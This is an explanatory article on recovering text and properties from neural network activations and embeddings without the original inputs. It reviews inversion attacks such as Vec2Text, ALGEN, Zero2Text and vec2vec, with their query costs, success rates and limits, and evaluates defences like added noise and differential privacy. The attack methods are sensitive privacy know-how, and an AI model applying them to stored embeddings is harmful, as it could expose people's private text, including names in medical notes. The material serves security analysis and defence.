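# Decoding neural network activations without access to the inputs that produced them

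## What activations are and what a decoder may know

Decoding activations means working backwards from the numbers inside a neural network to the input that produced them, or to something the network computed about that input. The network takes its input as a list of numbers and transforms that list in stages until it produces an output. The lists in between are the activations. The weights, which are the numbers adjusted during training, stay fixed afterwards. Researchers who study activations usually have the inputs because they chose them. Sometimes, though, the inputs have been lost or withheld, and only the activations are available. A decoder is any person or program that then tries to interpret the activations, such as a thief with a stolen database or a second network built for the task.

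Companies that store and send activations want them to reveal little about their users, while people who inspect AI systems want them to reveal a lot, above all about the system itself. In both cases, how much a decoder can recover depends heavily on what it has besides the activations.

### One sentence through a language model

A language model is a network that learns to predict the next piece of a text. To process the unfinished sentence "The capital of France is", a program first cuts it into five tokens, which are words or parts of words from a fixed list. The model then replaces each token with its own row from a large table. Each row is a vector (an ordered list of numbers). For a small model, *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) gives sizes of about 50,000 tokens in the list and about 768 numbers in each vector. Researchers call the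 table an embedding matrix, though "embedding" more often means one vector for a whole text.

At this stage the row for "France" is the same in every sentence. The layers change that. As Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay it out, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions, so that the vector at "is" receives a weighted mix of material from "France", "capital" and the other tokens before it. A feed-forward part then works on each position separately. Both parts add their result to the vector already there, which *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes in essentially this form:

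h(layer n) = h(layer n − 1) + attention(n) + feed-forward(n)

A hidden state is the vector h at one position after one layer. In a model with 12 layers, the five tokens of the 24-character sentence produce 60 hidden states, or 46,080 numbers. Each position in such a model attends only to itself and earlier positions, so the hidden state at "capital" is the same whether "France" or "Peru" follows, and only hidden states at the last position can reflect the whole sentence.

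To make a prediction, the model multiplies the final hidden state at that last position by another matrix, which gives one score for every token in the list. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. A decent model puts most of the probability on "Paris". Nothing up to this point is random, so the same text and weights give the same hidden states, apart from small rounding differences between machines.

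### One vector for a whole text

Thousands of numbers per sentence are unwieldy for search, so search systems use an encoder, a model that turns a text of any length into a single embedding. *EmbeddingGemma* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2025) describes Google's encoder of the same name, a typical example. The tokens pass through 24 layers, where each token can attend to those before and after it, and each comes out as a vector of 768 numbers. The encoder averages these vectors into one, then uses two more matrices to expand the average to 3,072 numbers and reduce it back to 768. The final embedding has 768 numbers whether the text is a five-word sentence or a full paragraph. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) mentions alternatives to averaging, such as keeping only the vector of a special summary token.

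Developers train the encoder on pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and a passage that answers it. They adjust the weights so that the two vectors in a pair move closer together and the vectors of unrelated passages move apart. This training does not require the encoder to preserve the exact wording. Many people have concluded that the wording is gone, and *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) describes this as a common unstated assumption behind systems that store embeddings.

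"Closer" usually refers to cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

cos(x, y) = (x · y) / (|x| |y|)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching numbers, divided by both lengths. It lies between −1 and 1. The vectors (3, 4) and (6, 8) score 1, because they point the same way; (3, 4) and (4, 3) score 0.96; (3, 4) and (−4, 3) score 0. The vectors' lengths don't affect the score, which is why Raelijohn, Gambs and Rajotte (2026), in *Embedding Inference Attack*, prefer it for texts of varying length. A decoder can also use it to check a guess, by embedding the guessed text and comparing the result with the target. But a high score shows only that the two vectors point in similar directions, and the texts may still differ in an important name or number.

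### Where vectors turn up without their inputs

The best-known place is the vector database, a store of embeddings that a search engine or chatbot compares with each new question. Some organisations keep only the vectors there to comply with policies on holding as little personal data as possible. Elaasar and Lopes add memory caches and traffic between the parts of a larger service.

The OECD's *Sensitive Data Exposed by Unsecured AI Systems* (2024) records that the firm Legit Security found hundreds of language-model servers and vector databases leaking corporate and personal data online. The security company UpGuard surveyed 406 open installations of Chroma, one such database, and found that most held little beyond test material, though some appeared to serve real chatbots. Often a leak needs no decoding because the text is stored next to the vectors. Orca Security, for example, found a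 database of a company's support tickets that contained working passwords in plain text. A leak of vectors alone is therefore a narrower case than reports of exposed databases might suggest, since it requires the owner to have discarded the text or kept it somewhere safer.

Activations also travel between machines. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies split inference, in which a user's device runs the first layers and sends only the resulting activations to a server. *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models* (2025) studies a collaborative version, in which several strangers each run a few layers.

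Even when a model runs on a single company's servers, some of its activations are stored. For every token, attention computes two vectors, a key and a value, and uses them again when processing later tokens. Servers keep these vectors in a key-value cache because recomputing them for the whole text at each new token would waste a great deal of time. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) reports that services typically encrypt the connection to the user but almost always process, move and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the replies too much.

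Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, distinguish black-box access (send inputs, see outputs), grey-box access (also some internals, such as hidden activations) and white-box access (everything, including the weights). Outside evaluators mostly get black-box access, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls access to internals "currently highly limited". The typical auditor therefore has inputs but no activations, the reverse of the database thief's situation. But a developer that wants to protect both its weights and its users' conversations could instead hand over a file of recorded activations. The auditor would then have to decode them without the inputs, as the thief does, and also check whether the file is genuine.

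### What the decoder is given

The least informed decoder has only the vectors. It can compute every cosine similarity among them and so find near-duplicates and clusters of texts, but it can't tell what any cluster is about. Applying the same rotation R to every vector leaves all cosine similarities unchanged, because rotation preserves both dot products (Rx · Ry = x · y) and lengths. Two encoders could differ by just such a rotation, so the direction that corresponds to medicine in one might correspond to football in the other, and the decoder couldn't use the similarities to tell which encoder produced the vectors.

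Having a general idea of the inputs helps the decoder. If the hidden texts are English emails, it can embed other English emails with its own encoder and try to match the shape of the resulting set of vectors to the shape of the original set. *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies roughly this problem. The decoder has a set of vectors from an unknown encoder, but it cannot query that encoder and has no details of its architecture or training data. The paper assumes only that the documents are text in a known language and that the decoder can query a different encoder without limit.

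With query access to the encoder, a decoder can guess and check by embedding a candidate text, comparing the result with the target vector, and revising the text. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* (2025) assumes this access and one target vector. Anyone can buy query access to a commercial encoder. A decoder can also learn the reverse mapping from paired data, which match vectors with their texts or with the vectors another model gives the same texts. The weights give the most access. Whoever holds them can compute every activation for any text, calculate how a small change to the input would shift each activation, and restart the network from the middle with altered values.

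This ordering is rough. A handful of leaked pairs without query access may well be less useful than an account with the encoder's provider, which yields as many pairs as one is willing to pay for. Raelijohn and colleagues compare published methods of inversion, the reconstruction of a text from its embedding, and every method they list needs either access to the encoder or leaked pairs. Jha and colleagues work without encoder access or leaked pairs.

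The phrase "without access to the inputs" also has two meanings that people confuse. It can mean that the decoder was built without any inputs, but far more often it means that the decoder lacks the input for the vector it is reading now, although many other inputs were used to build it. The attacker that Elaasar and Lopes describe cannot see the text behind the stolen vector, but Elaasar and Lopes built their decoders using about 8.8 million short web passages, each with its vector. Most methods called input-free are like this. Even the method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, which skips training on pairs, uses a language model trained on an enormous amount of text to propose the wording. Methods that use no inputs at all hardly exist. The rotation argument suggests why, since a decoder built without any inputs could report distances and not much else.

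A decoder trained on web passages will tend to produce text that resembles web passages. If its reading of a stolen vector is fluent, some of that fluency comes from the training texts and gives no information about the vector. This fluency is presumably most misleading when the hidden texts are of a different kind from the training texts.

### What there is to read

Suppose the hidden input was "The capital of France is Lyon". A decoder might try to recover the exact text, or only a property of it, such as that it is in English, concerns geography, or is false. A property can be enough for a thief. *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* argues that learning some confidential fact from a stolen database is much easier than recovering the exact text, and a more realistic threat.

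The third possible target is something the model itself represents, such as whether it treats the sentence as false. Researchers sometimes loosely call this a belief. It differs from the property "false" whenever the model is wrong. For example, a model that has learned incorrect geography might represent the sentence about France as true. A decoder that reported "true" would then describe the model correctly, even though the sentence is false. This target is much harder to check than the other two. Researchers can compare recovered text with the original and a predicted property with its correct label, but neither the original text nor the label establishes what the model represents.

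*Before the Choice* (2026) notes that in a deterministic model the complete input constrains the activations that follow, so hidden states contain no knowledge that the input lacked. It argues that the thing to study is how the model represents, organises and possibly uses the information in the input. Activations therefore add nothing for someone who has both the model and the text and could recompute them, but someone who has only the text can still learn about the model from them.

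Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) warn in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* that a variable may be decodable from a network's internals without playing any part in its behaviour. The usual way to test whether the network uses the variable is to remove or change that information and see whether the later computation changes as expected, which requires running the model. A decoder with only stored vectors can't do this, however accurate its readings are, so some claims about a model can't be established at the lower levels of access.

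### Present and extractable

Information can also sit in a vector where no available decoder can get it out. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, give the example of intercepted messages in code. In classical information theory the encrypted messages are highly informative about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To a reader with ordinary means they are close to worthless. So Xu and colleagues measure information relative to a set V of permitted decoders:

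I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y | X) is the lowest average surprise (minus the logarithm of the probability given to the right answer) that any decoder in V can reach when predicting Y from X, and H_V(Y) is the same quantity without X. The difference is how much X helps the best decoder in V. If V contains every possible function, this difference is Shannon's mutual information, and, as *Conditional probing* (2021) notes, two representations connected by a one-to-one mapping are equally useful. With a smaller V, one can be more useful than the other, and computation can create usable information. A language model's layers do roughly this. The hidden state at "is" makes "Paris" easy to decode, although the model could get everything the state contains about France from the 24 characters of input and its own weights.

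The most common small V is the set of linear probes. A linear probe computes w · h + b, a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state h plus a constant b, and outputs yes if the result is above zero. In an example from Ferrando and colleagues, a researcher builds a sentiment probe by collecting hidden states from positive and negative sentences, fitting w and b, and measuring accuracy on held-out states. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how earlier researchers used such classifiers to test whether a layer's activations encoded properties like syntactic categories or sentence length.

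Researchers keep probes simple on purpose, because a powerful probe might learn to compute the answer itself from other information in the vector, and its success would then reflect the probe more than the model. For this reason, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) separates three questions: whether the information is present, whether a linear decoder can extract it, and how complex a decoder has to be. A common control is to retrain the probe on scrambled labels. If it does nearly as well on those, it was probably memorising.

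*Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) points out that the information a restricted decoder extracts is a lower bound on the information present. If a decoder reliably recovers information from vectors it has never seen, the vectors contained that information. If it fails, a better decoder may still succeed, so a company whose stored embeddings withstood one attack has learned mainly that this attack doesn't work on them.

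Unlike a probe, an autoencoder needs no labels, and nobody has to know in advance what to look for. It is a network that learns to reproduce its own input after passing it through an intermediate code, so the input serves as the correct answer. In the sparse autoencoders that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the input is an activation vector from a language model, and the code is longer than the vector but mostly zeros. Training minimises the squared error of the copy plus a penalty on the size of the code, so each activation becomes approximately a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers call this training unsupervised, and it uses only activations. Naming a learned direction, however, usually requires input texts, because researchers look up those on which the direction is strongest.

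## Vec2Text: recovering text from an embedding when the encoder can be queried

An embedding is large enough to hold the exact wording of a short text. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes about 15.6 bits (log₂ 50,000), so 32 tokens take about 500 bits. An embedding of 768 numbers at 32 bits each has 24,576 bits, nearly fifty times as many. That is enough for about 1,570 tokens, or more in ordinary English, which needs fewer bits per token because much of it is predictable. The embedding may still not contain the exact wording, since the encoder's training doesn't require keeping it, and early attacks recovered only part of the text.

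### Words without order, then sentences

Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried to recover the words in a sentence, but not their order, from its embedding. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, their attacker can query the encoder but doesn't have its weights. The attacker embeds 200,000 sentences from books, trains a small network to list the words of a sentence from its vector, and runs the network on the vectors of other sentences. They scored the lists with F1, which combines the share of listed words that are in the sentence with the share of the sentence's words that are listed (100 is perfect). Scores ranged from 55 to 74 across four encoders. Training on Wikipedia sentences instead lowered the scores by less than five points, so the attacker didn't need to know what kind of text the vectors came from.

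An attacker who could only query BERT, a 12-layer encoder, recovered text with an F1 of 60, outperforming two attacks that used the weights. The first adjusted a candidate text step by step to make its embedding match the target, and recovered almost nothing (F1 below 1). An improved version, which first mapped the embedding back to an average of the word vectors at the bottom of the network, reached 50.

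In 2023 Li, Xu and Song tried to recover whole sentences with GEIA (generative embedding inversion attack). They trained a language model to reconstruct a sentence, given its embedding in place of the first token. The output is fluent but not necessarily accurate. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) tested a decoder of this type on 32-token passages. It scored 1.0 out of 100 on BLEU, which measures how many short runs of words two texts share, and its F1 of 47 was slightly below that of a decoder that only listed words. *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2025) re-examined GEIA and added a useful control. It compared the probability that the attacking model gave to the original words with and without the embedding, since only the difference comes from the embedding.

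### How Vec2Text works

Vec2Text is the method that Morris and colleagues proposed instead. It treats inversion as a search for the text whose embedding lies closest to the target:

x̂ = the text x that maximises cos(φ(x), e)

Here φ is the encoder and e is the stolen vector. There are about 10¹⁵⁰ possible texts of 32 tokens, too many to try them all, so Vec2Text uses two trained networks to select which ones to try.

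The attacker collects millions of ordinary passages and embeds each one. The first network, the inverter, learns from these pairs to generate a passage from its vector. The inverter is a language model that takes a sequence as input, so a small network expands the single vector into 16 vectors, which take the place of tokens. The inverter's first guess tends to have the right topic and many of the right words. On 32-token Wikipedia passages, its BLEU score was 32, and it never got a passage exactly right.

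The attacker then embeds the guess. The second network, the corrector, receives the target vector e, the guess's vector φ(x₀), the difference between the two, and the text of the guess, and writes a new text x₁. The attacker embeds x₁, gives the corrector the new difference, and repeats this for up to 50 rounds. The corrector learns only to turn a first guess into the true passage in one step, but it still works when the attacker applies it repeatedly.

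Morris and colleagues give an example of recovering a text about Nabo Gass, a German glass painter. The first guess had the right name but the wrong birthplace and year of birth, and its cosine similarity to the target was 0.85. The second guess corrected the year and scored 0.99, even though the day and place of birth were still wrong. The third lacked only a comma. The fourth was exact and scored 1.00.

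With beam search, the attacker keeps eight guesses instead of one. Each round, the attacker uses the corrector to generate eight new versions of each guess, embeds all 64, and keeps the eight whose embeddings are closest to the target. Fifty rounds take at most 3,200 queries per text.

The feedback from the encoder matters more than the first guess. Without beam search, Vec2Text recovered 52.0% of passages exactly after 50 rounds, while a version that never re-embedded its guesses recovered 4.2%. When the search started from the word "the" repeated 32 times, it reached 49.8% after 20 rounds, compared with 51.6% when it started from the inverter's guess.

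Query access also lets the attacker check the recovered text without seeing the original, by embedding it and comparing the result with the target embedding. If the cosine similarity is exactly 1, the text is almost certainly right. The check would fail if two different texts had the same embedding, but Morris and colleagues found no sign that such collisions were a problem.

### The results of 2023 and later tests

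Morris and colleagues attacked two encoders then in wide use: GTR-base, an open model with 768 numbers per vector, and OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, with 1,536. They trained on 5 million Wikipedia passages for GTR-base and on passages from MS MARCO, a collection of web text, for the OpenAI encoder. Embedding 5 million passages of 70 tokens cost only $35 at OpenAI's 2023 prices. Training the slowest model took about two days on four GPUs.

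With 50 rounds and beam search, Vec2Text recovered 92.0% of the 32-token Wikipedia passages exactly, compared with 40.6% without beam search. For the OpenAI encoder, the best exact-recovery rate fell from 60.9% at 32 tokens to 8.0% for passages averaging 81 tokens. The number of bits needed to encode the text can't explain this fall, because even 128 tokens need only about 2,000. The longer reconstructions still had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 and shared most of their words with the originals, so the search was getting close to the right text but not reaching it. Morris and colleagues didn't test beyond 128 tokens, although people often embed much longer documents.

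Their best-known test used hospital notes from MIMIC-III, a research database with the original names removed. They used a version in which other researchers had inserted fake names, cut each note to 32 tokens, and kept only notes that contained a name. The inverter alone recovered 11% of full names. The complete method recovered 89%, but it reproduced only 26% of the notes exactly and did worst on specific medical terms.

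*Rethinking the Privacy of Text Embeddings* (2025) repeated the experiments and, after one correction, got similar BLEU scores of 49.4 for GTR-base (originally 50.7) and 40.8 for the OpenAI encoder (originally 44.1). In November 2026, Elaasar and Lopes reported results on newer commercial encoders. Apart from capitalization and stray spaces, Vec2Text exactly recovered 24.5% of general instructions of 60 to 80 characters from OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small and 18.5% from Mistral's mistral-embed.

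These figures don't show that newer encoders are safer, because Elaasar and Lopes allowed only five corrections and no beam search, and under those conditions the recovery rate was only 11.1% even for GTR-base. The rate also varied widely with the kind of text. For text-embedding-3-small, it rose to 47.4% on health-related questions, perhaps because many of them follow a stock pattern, and dropped to 9.8% on code snippets. It fell from 24.5% to 19.8% when a language model reworded the general instructions, so familiar phrasing probably helps the decoder.

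### Attacks that need less

Vec2Text needs millions of encoder queries before it can recover text from its first embedding, and it needs new networks for each encoder. Later methods reduced one or both of these requirements.

Chen, Xu and Bjerva (2025), in *ALGEN*, start with an encoder of their own. They train a decoder for it on 150,000 public texts, which requires nothing from the victim. They then need some texts for which they have the victim's vectors, either from a leak or from queries. They embed the same texts with their own encoder and find the matrix W that best converts one set of vectors into the other:

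W = (VᵀV)⁻¹VᵀA

The rows of V are the victim's vectors and the rows of A are the attacker's. To read a new vector v, the attacker computes vW and passes the result to the decoder. With 1,000 pairs this gave a Rouge-L score of 41 on text-embedding-ada-002. (Rouge-L measures the longest series of words that two texts share in the same order, with gaps allowed, and 100 is perfect.)

With a single pair, the attack reached a Rouge-L of about 10, compared with 7 for random vectors. This is weak support for Chen and colleagues' further claim that the attack partly succeeds with one pair. A much better score is unlikely in that case, because W converts every vector into a multiple of the same attacker vector, so the decoder receives practically the same input whatever the hidden text was. The result with 30 pairs is more convincing, with a score above 20.

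*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* describes a method that doesn't need a separate inverter for each encoder. A language model proposes possible next tokens for a partial sentence, and the attacker embeds each extended version and keeps the 30 closest to the target embedding for the next step. The attacker first prompts the model for a story, and later for a sentence similar to the best result so far. A second model, trained once on results from a different encoder, then combines several attempts into one text. On 32-token web passages, the F1 scores were between 50 and 60.

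The method keeps 30 sentences at each step and tries 30 possible next tokens for each, which makes 900 candidates per token. The published settings therefore imply roughly 28,000 queries for one pass over 32 tokens and about 250,000 for the nine passes the paper used. The paper calls the method query-efficient, which is true if Vec2Text's training is counted, but after about twenty texts the attacker would have made as many queries as there are pairs in Vec2Text's training set.

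In *Zero2Text*, Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026) reduced this number. Their attacker also builds the sentence token by token with a language model, but scores most candidates with a local encoder. It sends only the most promising ones to the victim's encoder and uses the vectors it returns to update a matrix that converts local vectors into the victim's, much as in ALGEN. The attacker fits this matrix again for each stolen vector, so it needs no pairs beforehand. Each text took 2,180 queries on average. Many queries contained only the first few words of a sentence, so together they came to about 14,000 tokens, compared with 83,000 for Vec2Text.

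Xiao (2026), in *Embedding Inversion via Conditional Masked Diffusion Language Models*, recovers text without querying the encoder during the attack. The decoder starts with 32 blank positions and fills them in together over eight passes, guided by the vector. The attacker still has to query the encoder beforehand to train the decoder, and Xiao trained a separate decoder for each encoder on 2 million texts. For the most vulnerable encoder, Xiao reports 81.3% of tokens correct, which leaves an average of about six wrong tokens in a 32-token text. Xiao lists this figure next to the number of training steps and doesn't say whether it comes from texts that the decoder had not seen in training, so it may overstate accuracy on new texts.

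| Attack | Queries or pairs needed beforehand | Queries per stolen vector | Texts | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vec2Text, Morris and colleagues | millions | about 3,100 | 32 tokens | 92.0% exact (GTR-base), 60.9% exact (ada-002) |
| Vec2Text, Elaasar and Lopes | millions | about 6 | 60–80 characters | 24.5% exact (text-embedding-3-small) |
| ALGEN, Chen and colleagues | 1,000 pairs | none | samples of web text | Rouge-L 41 (ada-002) |
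| *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* | none | about 250,000 | 32 tokens | F1 50–60 (four open encoders) |
| Zero2Text, Kim and colleagues | none | 2,180 | up to 32 tokens | Rouge-L 26 (text-embedding-3-small) |
| Masked diffusion, Xiao | 2 million | none | 32 tokens | up to 81.3% of tokens correct (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B) |

The last column can't be used to rank the methods, because exact recovery, token accuracy, F1 and Rouge-L measure different things, and even two Rouge-L scores may come from tests of very different difficulty. ALGEN scored 41 on texts of the same kind as its 1,000 pairs. When Kim and colleagues gave it pairs from one source and tested it on another, it scored about 14, clearly worse than Zero2Text's 26 on the same test. They also report a Rouge-L of about 8 for Vec2Text, but they had trained it on 1,000 pairs instead of millions. That result shows that Vec2Text needs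 a lot of data, but not that Zero2Text would beat a fully trained Vec2Text, and the 2023 results suggest the opposite for 32-token texts.

### Getting the facts without the wording

Exact recovery is a poor guide to how much a thief learns. A web passage in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* put the price of removing a 45-foot tree at about $450. The reconstruction included both the height and the price, but it doesn't count as exact recovery because the wording differed. The second guess about Nabo Gass got the birthplace wrong even though nearly all its wording was right.

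*Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion* measured leaked facts more directly by attacking embeddings of Enron emails and having GPT-4 compare each reconstruction with the original. GPT-4 judged that 82% to 92% of the reconstructions leaked some information about the original, depending on the encoder. For the encoder with the highest rate, the F1 score was only 22. The reconstructions were ungrammatical but often informative, and one included both a promotion and the new job title.

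"Any information" is a weak criterion, though, because a reconstruction that revealed only that somebody was congratulating somebody would meet it. A control in which GPT-4 compared reconstructions with the wrong emails would show how often it gives a positive answer by default. Chen and colleagues used a stricter measure, checking which names, organisations, dates and numbers ALGEN recovered, and found F1 scores between 20 and 24 overall and somewhat higher for organisations. The recovery of 89% of names from the hospital notes remains the strongest evidence that specific facts can leak, but it comes from the attack that needs the most resources.

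An embedding can leak information about a text, such as who wrote it, even if the text is never reconstructed. Song and Raghunathan trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 sentences by each of several hundred authors, then used it to guess who wrote other sentences. Its accuracy was 1.5 to 3 times that of earlier methods that worked from the text. The encoders that leaked the most about authorship had been trained on pairs of neighbouring sentences. Neighbouring sentences usually share an author, so training that moves their vectors together probably also makes authorship easier to infer.

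### Noise and other defences

The simplest defence is to add a small random number to each entry of a vector before storing it. Morris and colleagues tested this on GTR-base with ten rounds of correction. They measured search quality with NDCG@10, which is higher when the right documents rank near the top of the first ten results.

| Size of the noise | Search quality (NDCG@10) | Vec2Text's BLEU |
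|---|---|---|
| none | 0.302 | 80.4 |
| 0.001 | 0.302 | 72.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.296 | 10.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.1 |

At 0.01 the defence looks excellent, since search loses 2% of its quality and the attack loses most of its accuracy. Geometry helps explain why. For a vector with 768 numbers and length 1, this noise adds a random vector about 0.28 long, so even the correct text has a cosine similarity of only about 0.96 to the stored vector. Search can tolerate that because unrelated documents are much further away, but Vec2Text relies on differences in similarity between 0.99 and 1 to get dates and spellings right. The attacker also can no longer check for an exact match. Noise of 0.1 adds a vector about 2.8 long, which overwhelms the original for both search and the attack.

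But Morris and colleagues had trained Vec2Text only on clean vectors, and they warned that training on noisy ones might restore some of its accuracy. The method in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, which doesn't try to recover the exact wording, had an F1 of 54 on GTR-base both without noise and with noise of 0.01. At 0.1, where search no longer worked at all, it still scored 32. Part of both scores probably comes from common words that any two English passages share. On text-embedding-ada-002, noise of 0.01 lowered ALGEN's Rouge-L only from 38 to 36, while it lowered the accuracy of a classifier that used the same vectors from 74.5% to 67%. So noise that is weak enough to keep the vectors useful may prevent exact recovery, but it doesn't reliably prevent an attacker from recovering the gist.

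Local differential privacy is a stronger version of this idea. It chooses the noise so that a reader can't confidently tell which of two similar texts produced a vector. A number called the privacy budget sets the amount of noise, and a smaller budget means more noise. Chen and colleagues tested budgets from 1 to 12. ALGEN's Rouge-L scores fell to between 11 and 13, and random vectors scored 12, so the defence seems to have stopped ALGEN completely. They nevertheless concluded that no defence was effective, because ALGEN kept more than a quarter of its original score. They report that classifiers remained almost as accurate at a budget of 12, but they didn't measure search quality.

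Kim and colleagues found that the same type of defence only lowered Zero2Text's Rouge-L from 26 to 23. However, they set the budget per dimension, which for a vector with 1,536 numbers comes to between 384 and 6,144 in total. If both papers define the budget in the same way, their noise was far weaker than that in the ALGEN tests. At their strongest setting, Zero2Text fell to 14, not far above the 10 it scored with purely random perturbation. It is still unknown whether any attack, including search, can recover text through noise as strong as that in the ALGEN tests.

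Other defences change the encoder or rearrange its output. Song and Raghunathan trained encoders together with a simulated attacker and penalised the encoder whenever the attacker succeeded. This reduced the recovery of words by about 30% and of authorship by about 80%, with a small loss on other tasks, but it requires retraining the encoder. Chen and colleagues tried storing the numbers of every vector in the same secret order. This preserves cosine similarities, as a rotation does, so search works as before. It should also block an attacker who can query only the public encoder, because the correct text no longer produces the stored vector. But ALGEN learns its matrix from pairs that include the reordered vectors, so the matrix largely undoes the reordering, and Rouge-L fell only from 38 to 34.

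Morris and colleagues recommend protecting embeddings as carefully as the text itself. The reordering test suggests that keeping the encoder secret might also protect them. An attacker would then face the harder problem that Jha and colleagues studied.

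## vec2vec: reading embeddings from an unknown encoder

An attacker who can't query the victim's encoder and has no known pairs can't use any of the attacks described so far. For this case, Jha and colleagues built vec2vec, a network that learns to translate the stolen vectors into the space of a different, known encoder that the attacker can query. If a translated vector lands near the one the known encoder would have given the same text, the attacker can read it with methods made for that encoder. vec2vec has to learn the translation with no initial alignment between the two spaces, because unrelated encoders give the same text vectors with a cosine similarity of about 0, as if the directions were random.

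### Matching shapes without labels

A small example shows why this could work. Suppose an encoder turns four texts, about cooking, football, medicine and tax, into four points on a sheet of paper. A second encoder puts them at the same distances from each other, but its sheet is rotated and has no labels. There are 24 ways to pair the points on the two sheets. If the six distances are all different, only one pairing makes every distance agree, and an attacker can use it to copy the labels across. If the points form a rectangle, four pairings fit equally well, and three of them put the wrong label on every point. This is because a rectangle looks the same after a half turn or a flip across either axis.

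In practice, the two encoders have processed different texts, so no point has an exact partner. The attacker has to match the shapes of two clouds of points, using features such as a dense cluster that lies near one small cluster and far from another. *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* (Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues, 2026) shows that if two models agree on distances, the correct matching is unique exactly when the data have no symmetry, meaning a rearrangement that preserves all the distances and how common each kind of data is. The paper also proves that an arbitrarily small change to the data can remove such symmetries.

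Encoder training makes the attack harder. It pushes the vectors of unrelated texts apart, which tends to spread them evenly over a sphere, and an evenly covered sphere looks the same after any rotation. Real encoders spread their vectors much less evenly than this. Dar (2025) reports in *mini-vec2vec* that the average of all vectors is roughly 30% to 70% as long as a single vector, whereas the average of evenly spread vectors would be close to zero.

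Syrota and colleagues prove their result for a distance that any two models of the same data share, but computing that distance requires the model. An attacker who has only vectors must use ordinary distances between them and hope that the two encoders roughly agree on them.

### Why two encoders might agree

Researchers first found such agreement in word vectors. As Dar recounts, Mikolov and colleagues noticed in 2013 that word vectors for different languages form similar shapes, and they used a small bilingual dictionary to fit a linear map from one language to another. Later methods didn't need the dictionary. Some trained the map until a second network could no longer distinguish mapped vectors from real vectors of the target language, and others searched directly for the pairing of words that best preserved the distances between them. Words are easier to match than texts, because a vocabulary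 is a fairly short list, most words have a counterpart in the other language, and word frequencies provide a further clue, whereas two collections of passages may have no passage in common.

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed a general explanation for such similarities, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. It holds that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they grow, even if one learns from images and another from text. Jha and colleagues propose a stronger version for networks with the same training objective and type of data. They conjecture that these networks become similar enough for someone to learn a translation between them without any paired embeddings. A working translator confirms this for the encoders it was tried on, but a failure to learn one is little evidence against the conjecture, because the training method may have been too weak.

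### How vec2vec learns to translate

vec2vec is built from several small networks. An input adapter A₁ converts vectors from the unknown encoder into an intermediate format, a shared network T processes them, and an output adapter B₂ converts the result into a vector for the known encoder. A₂ and B₁ do the same in the opposite direction. The two translations are:

F₁(u) = B₂(T(A₁(u))) and F₂(v) = B₁(T(A₂(v)))

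Here u is a vector from the unknown encoder and v is one from the known encoder. There are no correct translations to learn from, so training instead minimises four losses (penalties that shrink as the network improves).

The adversarial loss makes translations resemble real vectors. A separate network, called a discriminator, learns to distinguish translated vectors from real ones, while vec2vec learns to produce translations that the discriminator can't distinguish from real vectors. Further discriminators compare the two encoders' vectors in the intermediate format. But this loss compares the vectors only as collections, so a translator that swapped medicine and football could still score well if the two topics were about equally common and formed similar clusters.

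The reconstruction loss penalises changes to a vector when it is converted into the intermediate format and back to its own encoder's format, so B₁(T(A₁(u))) should be close to u. The cycle-consistency loss does the same for a vector translated into the other encoder's format and back, so F₂(F₁(u)) should be close to u. Both losses still allow the swap if F₂ swaps the topics back. The fourth loss, vector space preservation, penalises changes in the dot products between vectors, so F₁(u) · F₁(u′) should be close to u · u′. This rules out the swap unless medicine and football have the same pattern of similarities to everything else. The three wrong pairings of the rectangle would satisfy all four losses, so vec2vec depends on the real shape being irregular.

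Jha and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They translated vectors from the encoder GTE into the space of another encoder, GTR, and ranked 8,192 GTR vectors by their similarity to each translation. The full method ranked the right text first 91% of the time, and the right text's average rank was 2.6. When they removed any one of vector space preservation, cycle consistency or the discriminators for the intermediate format, the right text came first 0% of the time, to the nearest percent. Its average rank was then between 3,897 and 4,197, close to the 4,096 expected from random guessing.

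Vec2vec's training is unreliable, so bad luck could explain some of the failures in the ablation table unless each of the five reduced versions was trained several times. That possibility weakens what looks like strong evidence that every part is necessary. When Jha and colleagues trained vec2vec from 15 random starting points on a pair of unrelated encoders, only three runs reached 80% accuracy in the time allowed. At that rate, five single runs would all fail about a third of the time, even with nothing removed. Removing both vector space preservation and cycle consistency also gave a slightly better average rank (3,365) than removing either one alone.

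### How often the right text comes first

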